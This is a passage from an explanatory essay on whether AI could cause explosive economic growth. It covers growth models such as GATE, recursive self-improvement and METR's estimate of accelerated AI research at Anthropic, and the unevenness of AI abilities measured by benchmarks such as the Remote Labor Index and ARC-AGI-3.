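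The result is sensitive to that $15,000 cost. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and require people to invest everything they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, so the cost would take a little over eight years to fall back to $15,000. They also left out robots. If every AI worker needed an industrial robot, which cost around $100,000, the required investment would rise from 20 to 83 percent of output.

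In their equation, AI workers can also manage with very little equipment. Their calculation uses about $424,000 of capital per American worker, although this includes things like housing. When investment is divided for the fastest growth, each AI worker has about $6,400 of capital besides its own computing hardware. This could be enough for an AI accountant, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for an AI builder or miner. The calculation therefore suits remote work much better than the whole economy.

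The third possibility is a temporary surge as AI takes over existing work. Under middling assumptions about how much tasks depend on one another, automating 90 percent of them raises output a hundredfold. If this happened within 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year, but over 40 years it would average about 12 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the other two because it assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour. They estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

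They then considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Likely to prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | A lasting worldwide ban is hard to enforce when the gains are huge and training gets cheaper | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold | Unlikely |
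| Automation takes many decades | It should take 30 to 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | People would have to keep around a quarter of tasks, and other tasks would have to depend heavily on them | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors have been small, and statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
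| Research becomes much harder | Growing numbers of AI workers could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | This probably applies to only 5 to 10 percent of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them turned labour into something that investment can increase | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit production | The economy is still very far from those limits | Very unlikely |

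Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless concluded that explosive growth this century was only "about as likely as not", even if AI could do almost all work. Several small risks can add up to a large one. If "unlikely" meant a 15 percent chance and "very unlikely" a 5 percent chance, and the nine objections were independent, there would be a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are linked, because very capable AI would help to overcome many obstacles, and this raises the chance that they all fail together.

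The reply about earlier technologies is persuasive if AI can replace workers in general, since no previous invention could. The replies on land and energy show that the planet has room for a much larger economy, but not that the economy could grow by 30 percent a year. China, the main precedent for very fast growth, sustained around 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent. In his 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu acknowledged that such cases were catch-up growth, in which poorer countries can adopt methods that richer ones have already developed.

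### GATE, a simulation of the same argument

*GATE* (Epoch AI, March 2025) turned this reasoning into a simulation of the world economy. Part of each year's output goes into chips, data centres and research on better software. This increases "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently AI software uses it. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and more digital workers are available for the tasks it already does. Output rises, and some of the increase funds the next round of investment.

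In GATE's default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to Epoch AI, and it passes 30 percent when AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent. This weakens the case for a single threshold, because partial automation is enough for extremely fast growth. The result depends on an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. With a lower value, the remaining human tasks would limit growth more and delay the acceleration.

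*GATE* includes some friction. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital costs more when done quickly, energy can limit computing, and users of the model can make its simulated investors uncertain about how soon AI will work. The model leaves out regulation, shortages of training data and new tasks that people might take up as machines do the old ones. It also doesn't separate physical from mental work, although robots may take longer to develop than software. Most of these omissions make growth look faster, but GATE also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, which makes growth look slower.

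The simulation also assumes that a single planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of making one typical household as well off as possible. Unlike real companies, the planner doesn't have to worry about finding customers or about competitors copying its products, so the simulation cannot show whether private investors would pay for so many chips and data centres. The economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that he still finds models based on the share of tasks automated insightful in a general way, but less useful than he once did.

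Neither the 2023 analysis nor GATE has been properly tested, because AI cannot yet replace workers across most of the economy. AI's abilities have advanced quickly since both appeared, and the small effects on productivity so far fit either model. But GATE's default settings imply that the effects should become very large while people still do most of the work.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

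Moll and Imas accept the mathematics and show that an adapted version of a standard textbook model also produces explosive growth when capital replaces labour. They object that growth reaches double digits only if five assumptions all hold. Erdil and Besiroglu reason in much the same way, since any one of their nine objections could prevent explosive growth. Much of the difference between the two pairs comes from the period they consider. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the whole century, whereas Moll and Imas consider the next 10 to 15 years and say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so both pairs could be right.

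The first assumption is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. In GATE, growth can exceed 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated, so automation does not have to reach the whole economy. The assumption of speed is harder to defend, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own upper limit of 30 to 40 years for full automation is two or three times as long as the period Moll and Imas have in mind.

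Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If output of automated goods grows 40 percent a year and output of everything else grows 2 percent, total growth is 21 percent when half of spending goes on automated goods, but less than 6 percent when only a tenth does. Moll and Imas think spending could move to goods that require scarce materials, to "messy jobs" and to "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that relational goods will take a growing share of spending as other things become cheap. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that a messy job can survive even when AI can do most of its tasks.

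The West Coast reply is that inventors keep giving people new things to buy. People are vastly richer than they were in the Middle Ages, but they still spend only a tiny share of their money on live performers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people insisted on human labour for 5 to 10 percent of tasks, output could still rise at least a thousandfold. This depends on people being fairly willing to replace one kind of good with another, and the rise could take a very long time.

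Fast, broad automation also requires that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's warning that the people who depend on wages also buy most products. Firms may therefore lose customers if these people lose their jobs.

When machines replace workers, income goes to the machines' owners instead, who can spend it on themselves or on more machines. Governments can also tax it and pass it on to other people. In the 45 percent case, half of everything produced is new capital, so firms are the largest customers. But they will buy it only if they expect to sell what it makes, and the high saving that makes growth fast in the equation also means less consumer spending. If the owners want to save more than firms want to invest, output could fall short of what the machines can produce. This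 is a gap in the case for fast growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu do not include it among their nine objections and GATE rules it out by assuming a planner.

Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI does not lead to cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value. The nearest objection Erdil and Besiroglu consider is that AI may be unreliable, which is a different problem. A single attack would probably not prevent fast growth, because an economy growing by 15 percent a year could make up a loss of a tenth of its output in about nine months. Repeated attacks would matter more, because they would act like faster depreciation. If they destroyed an extra 10 percent of capital every year, growth would fall by ten percentage points.

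The last assumption is that technology advances explosively because AI automates research. Advocates of fast growth can reply that this assumption is unnecessary, since Y = AK gives rapid growth with no new technology. But Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. Trammell helps explain why in his conversation with Epoch AI, where he imagines an empire in which people consume only horses. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would make its people as well off as a middle-class American today. Producing more of the same things has limited value, so an economy with billions of AI workers would still need them to invent something new.

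## Would AI that speeds up research also speed up the economy?

The case for fast growth depends partly on AI that can invent new goods and services. AI companies are trying to speed up their own research first. If AI helps people build better AI, that AI can help more with the next version, and progress may get faster each time. People often call this recursive self-improvement.

Faster AI research would make the whole economy grow faster only if AI also sped up research in other fields, such as medicine and materials, and firms turned the discoveries into goods and services. Writers on both coasts often treat these steps as one, although most of the evidence from 2026 is about AI research alone.

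### The loop and the condition for it to sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the loop in terms of algorithmic efficiency. This doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. The loop has four steps:

1. Researchers find a more efficient way to train AI.
2. The same computer chips then produce a more capable model.
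3. The model writes code and runs experiments, so research effort rises even if the company hires nobody.
4. The extra effort leads to further gains in efficiency.

Each round may be larger or smaller than the one before, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Economists express this with an idea equation, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 1995 growth model by Chad Jones:

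new ideas per year = R^λ × Z^(1−β)

R is research effort, which includes people, AI and the computing power for experiments. Z is the existing stock of ideas, in this case algorithmic efficiency. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by Z gives the growth rate:

growth of Z = R^λ / Z^β

If β is positive, growth slows as Z rises unless R rises too. In the long run, Z rises in proportion to R^(λ/β), and the ratio λ/β is called the return to research. If the return is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If it is one third, research effort has to rise eightfold to double efficiency.

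Progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips if

λ/β × (percentage rise in R caused by a 1 percent rise in Z) > 1

With a return of 1, this means that doubling algorithmic efficiency has to make AI so much better that research effort more than doubles.

Machines could do all AI research and still make slower and slower progress if each idea were much harder to find than the last. So the mathematician I. J. Good went too far in 1965 when he wrote that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" if a machine could design even better machines.

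### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each point raised research effort by about 15 percent.

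They put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, but the effect of each extra point also seems to be growing.

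At 9 percent a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half. A 1 percent improvement in efficiency then leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. AI could thus more than double the pace of progress, but the loop cannot sustain itself, so progress would still depend on companies adding people and chips.

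The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself. But effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would imply a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

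### What METR found at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

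The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says this figure may be lower because tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

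Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Still, the result is higher than the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected, which Mowshowitz notes was a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

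Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

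That is the company's forecast, so METR's estimate is better evidence about the present. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### People, algorithms and chips

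If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra explains that AI improves through better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same chips takes nine times as much labour (3²). The labour needed rises as the easy ideas run out, so Cotra suggests that researchers now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The figures are close, but Cotra's depends on rough assumptions and the staff's on impressions of their own work.

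Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence on one of those assumptions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI's capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. If algorithms account for three quarters of past progress, they need to improve only 2.3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which would require researchers to work a little over five times as fast.

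Kaplan's figures also favour the West Coast view because companies can improve their algorithms without building more data centres. A shortage of training chips may therefore hold them back less than outsiders thought. But Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. Researchers who think ten times as fast may therefore spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

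Some new algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If algorithms work this way, past growth in computing made researchers look more productive than they were, and progress would slow if computing stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

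AI could also cause a growth spurt that soon ends. AI is probably best at improving parts of the training process where a computer can easily check the result, and some of those parts have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity. AI can double its efficiency only once, because the software would then be using the whole chip.

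### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Progress in mathematics has persuaded some people that AI research will speed up much further. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the proof was ready for a computer to check a day after the models found it.

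Such results helped change Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year.

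Patel still holds his earlier objection that AI learns too little on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore requires automated research to overcome weaknesses in today's models.

A computer can score the result of an AI experiment, just as it can check a mathematical proof. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training method may take thousands of chips. Researchers also do not know whether a model that scores higher on tests will be more useful in an office or a hospital. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can find new ideas, but weaker evidence that it can find the ideas that matter most for AI research.

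Ege Erdil, who made one of the main cases for explosive growth in 2023, expects a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

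Patel's date of 2030 and Erdil's date of 2040 are for different events. AI could match the knowledge of the best surgeons and engineers years before robots could do the physical work. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but that is far from full automation. Some of the ten-year gap may therefore be the time between AI gaining this expertise and robots doing the physical work, though Erdil also doubts that an intelligence explosion will come so soon.

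### From AI research to other science

The loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve faster while broad ones kept improving at the same pace.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency at first makes AI 10 percent better at ordinary work. If efficiency later doubles twice as often, but each doubling brings only a 5 percent improvement, AI gets better at ordinary work no faster than before. This could happen if computing power and clever algorithms are enough for programming and mathematics, but other work requires data that AI companies do not have.

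METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it mostly concerns acceleration in narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in broad capabilities. They imagine solutions to famous mathematical problems and breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. They add that narrow gains could spread if an AI system trying to raise its test scores discovered a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any job.

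Scientists in other fields already use AI heavily. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

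AI may still have sped up science, because a laboratory that comes up with 50 percent more hypotheses and tests 20 percent more is learning faster even as its backlog grows. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save. Still, it suggests that many laboratories now have more trouble testing ideas than coming up with them, which would make further improvements in AI's ability to generate hypotheses less valuable.

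Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, makes this point more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Research has its own bottlenecks, so speeding up one part helps less and less if people still have to do the rest. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI system that designs it in a day shortens the whole process by only a fifth.

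People who expect fast progress reply that scientists can use AI to ease the bottlenecks. It could design better laboratory robots, simulate experiments or plan trials that need fewer patients. It could also choose better drugs to test. If one drug in ten passes its trials and AI raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial became faster.

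The reply is convincing where the bottleneck is a shortage of information or good design, but less so where the delay is part of the experiment. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years must wait five years unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. AI may help them find one, but they need long trials to confirm that the sign is reliable. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some sciences to speed up much more than others, but a weaker reason to think that science as a whole will not speed up.

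### From discoveries to growth

The idea equation also applies to the whole economy, where Z is the general level of technology. The return to research is probably much lower across the economy than in AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research.

Suppose the return across the economy is one third. If AI multiplies research effort by ten, productivity eventually rises to about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. This would add a little over 5 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 15 years, or a little under 2 points if spread over 40. The extra growth would then stop unless research effort kept rising. For productivity to grow by 15 percent a year for 15 years, research effort would have to rise more than 500-fold. Copies of AI systems might provide that much thinking,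 but 500 times as many laboratories and test sites would be hard to build.

A surge in AI research could therefore make the economy grow very fast by historical standards, but still far more slowly than many on the West Coast expect. Growth could be faster if machines also replaced workers in production, since output could then rise without new ideas. It could be slower if firms took a long time to adopt the discoveries.

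Economic growth also helps AI research by funding more chips, as in the GATE simulation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide most of the money they spend. A company can keep expanding this way for some time while the rest of the economy barely changes.

But the industry cannot grow faster than the economy for long. If AI companies' combined spending started at $1 trillion a year and tripled every year, after five years it would reach $243 trillion, about twice what the whole world now produces in a year. Long before then, either the rest of the economy would have to grow much faster or AI companies would have to make progress without such large increases in spending.

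## How uneven are AI's abilities, and will the gaps close?

The drop-in remote worker that many people on the West Coast expect would need every ability that a job requires. Today's AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others. In the autumn of 2026, AI proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, but it still often failed at office chores. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a test of 100 everyday tasks in realistic workspaces full of emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. Even agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that used the leading models left four in ten tasks incomplete on average.

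Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. If it lasts, people will keep doing the parts of jobs that AI does badly, and change is likely to be gradual. If AI companies soon fix the weak spots, AI could pass the capability threshold in many jobs at about the same time.

### What jaggedness means

Jaggedness is unevenness across tasks, compared with what people can do. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They first compare a model's score on each task with people's scores:

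z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If z is 1, the model does better than about 84 percent of people, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z to between −3 and 3, so that one superhuman result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

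J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | z-score in mathematics | z-score in visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

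The newer model is better at both tasks, and its abilities are less uneven because the weaker one improved more. Two tasks are too few to show a general trend.

Jaggedness measures how much a model's ability varies across tasks, whatever its overall level. A model that is equally bad or equally good at everything has an index of 0. A model with z-scores of −1 and 1 is as jagged as one with z-scores of 1 and 3, but the second beats the average person at both tasks. Jaggedness therefore prevents automation only when a model's weak spots fall below the standard that a job requires.

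Jaggedness also differs from unreliability, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and two AI systems each succeed at 90 percent of them on average. The unreliable system has a 90 percent chance of success at every task, so it completes the whole job about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). If someone can spot each failure and let the system retry that task once, it completes the job about 90 percent of the time. The jagged system always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth. It never completes the job, however often it tries, but an employer can give the tenth task to a person and leave the rest to AI.

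### The experiment with consultants

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the others worked without AI.

Researchers gave some consultants 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as suggesting new products and writing marketing material, and expected GPT-4 to be good at them. Consultants who used it completed about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher.

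Other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet figures were misleading unless the consultants also considered the interview notes. About 84 percent of those without AI reached the right answer. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting, so the consultants had little warning that GPT-4 would help with one and mislead them on the other. The figures come from a model that is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the brand problem. But the experiment shows that a tool can make people's work worse even if it is better than they are at most tasks, because they may trust it on the tasks it does badly.

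### Why the gaps exist

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives several reasons in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. One is that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Nobody can quickly score a business strategy, because it may take years to succeed or fail. A plan for a child's summer is also hard to score, because it depends on dates, reviews and which camps the child's friends are attending. Planning a summer doesn't take great intellect, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

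Ease of checking doesn't fully explain why AI does better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for AI research work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model). Computers can test most programs automatically, so something else must make those tasks hard.

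A second cause is that much of what workers know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. One of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown manages research funds through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. An AI system cannot learn this from documents alone. A company that built one that could do the job at Georgetown might have to start again for the next university.

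In their essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor further conclude that if developers can learn what a job requires only by using AI in real workplaces, then AI can improve only as fast as firms adopt it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts chess with driving. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to test them on real roads. People who expect fast progress reply that an AI that became extremely good at programming might also learn general skills, such as planning, and then need much less practice in other fields.

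Memory is another weak spot. As Patel complained to Amodei, AI learns little from doing a job. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania and was one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, describes research in which AI improved rapidly at reading, mathematics and reasoning but hardly at all at memory. Such a weakness can interrupt otherwise capable work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, but a person had to step in once. At one point the agent forgot where it had stored some login details.

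AI also lags at physical work, and Toner thinks this affects many jobs that look purely mental. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds out why they don't quite work and tries again. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment, and Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience could do as well. Similarly, an event planner can do most of the job online but will probably do it better after walking around the venue.

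Toner's last reason is that some AI systems, such as those that handle payments or military intelligence, face people who want to trick them. A scientist's assistants, by contrast, all want the experiment to succeed. This gap may be the slowest to close, because attackers can use better AI too.

### How quickly measured gaps have closed

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, video animation, games and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's.

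The best agent in October 2025 passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were basic. About 36 percent of the work was incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and about 18 percent had problems such as corrupt or empty files. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed on 41.3 percent.

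A freelance project is closer to a whole job than most tests of AI are, but Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions cover several of the kinds of work that Toner expects to be hardest for AI, so even a score of 100 percent on the index would not show that AI could replace an employee.

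The score also counts cheap and expensive projects equally. The best agent in 2025 successfully completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only about 1.2 percent of the total value of all the projects. If AI still does better on cheaper projects, it can do less than 41.3 percent of the work by value.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still replace a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. Evaluators took about 11 minutes on average to judge each piece of work. A client could let AI try every project, spend a few minutes checking each result and hire a freelancer only for the failures. A real client would probably take longer to check, because the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished human version, which the client would not have.

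ARC-AGI-3 is almost the opposite kind of test. An AI system plays small, abstract games without instructions and has to work out by experiment what the goal is and how to reach it in few moves. The games require almost no specialist knowledge, so they measure how well AI learns something unfamiliar. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

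ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. That ability is useful in a new employee, but most jobs also require people to remember what they learned months ago, deal with colleagues and decide which goals are worth pursuing. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also fits the explanation that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, since a computer can score every game. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence against lasting gaps, because people have to judge the work and much of it is a matter of taste.

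A model's score can also depend heavily on the software that connects it to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Some apparent gaps in ability may therefore close when engineers improve the software around a model, which is usually faster than training a new one.

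### Sudden jumps or lasting unevenness

Mollick argues that a single weakness can hold back progress in a whole area. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient," a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian who found that this often happened as electrical systems developed. AI companies look for these weaknesses and concentrate on them, so when they fix one, AI may suddenly be able to do many new things.

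In 2025, for example, AI could already summarise a book and plan a presentation about it, but it made dull slides because it had to build them with computer code. Google's Nano Banana Pro then became good enough at drawing images with readable text to produce each slide as a single picture. Better images made AI more useful for presentations, documents and diagrams at once. As another example, Mollick says in a Sana Labs podcast that models trained to reason step by step became good at both counting the letters in a word and solving Olympiad mathematics problems, two earlier weaknesses that seem to have little in common. He adds that progress is usually more gradual.

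Small weaknesses can also temporarily prevent full automation. In one study that Mollick describes, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. In two days, the model did what would normally be about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so the process still needed a person. This gap was easy to close because the model lacked access, not intelligence, and agents can now use email.

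A more optimistic view is that uneven abilities won't matter for long. Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities keep growing while people's stay roughly fixed, until AI is better than people even at its worst tasks. Mollick is less sure, because the memory problem may be harder to solve than researchers expect. He also expects each jump in AI's abilities to leave other tasks that need people.

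By November 2026, Mollick thought the remaining gaps had become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Its weak spots are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. But he points out that most jobs also involve other people or the physical world, which his definition leaves out.

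Toner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven for longer, though she accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at everything and could be very disruptive before then. She objects to reasoning that skips straight to the end of a trend. Some abilities may arrive years before others, and their order will affect which firms and workers gain. She therefore doubts the idea of a drop-in remote worker. She thinks that by the time AI could do everything a remote employee does, its stronger abilities might already have changed the economy in other ways.

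*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes further and argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which used two then-unpublished research papers. The experiment gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the papers firmly rejected the results.

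The experiment is good evidence that the gap exists but much weaker evidence that it is growing, because the researchers tested agents on only two papers, at one point in time. The authors who judged the results also already knew one good answer to each question, which may have made them less receptive to others. The experiment dates from August, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such experiments with newer models.

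### Distorted intelligence

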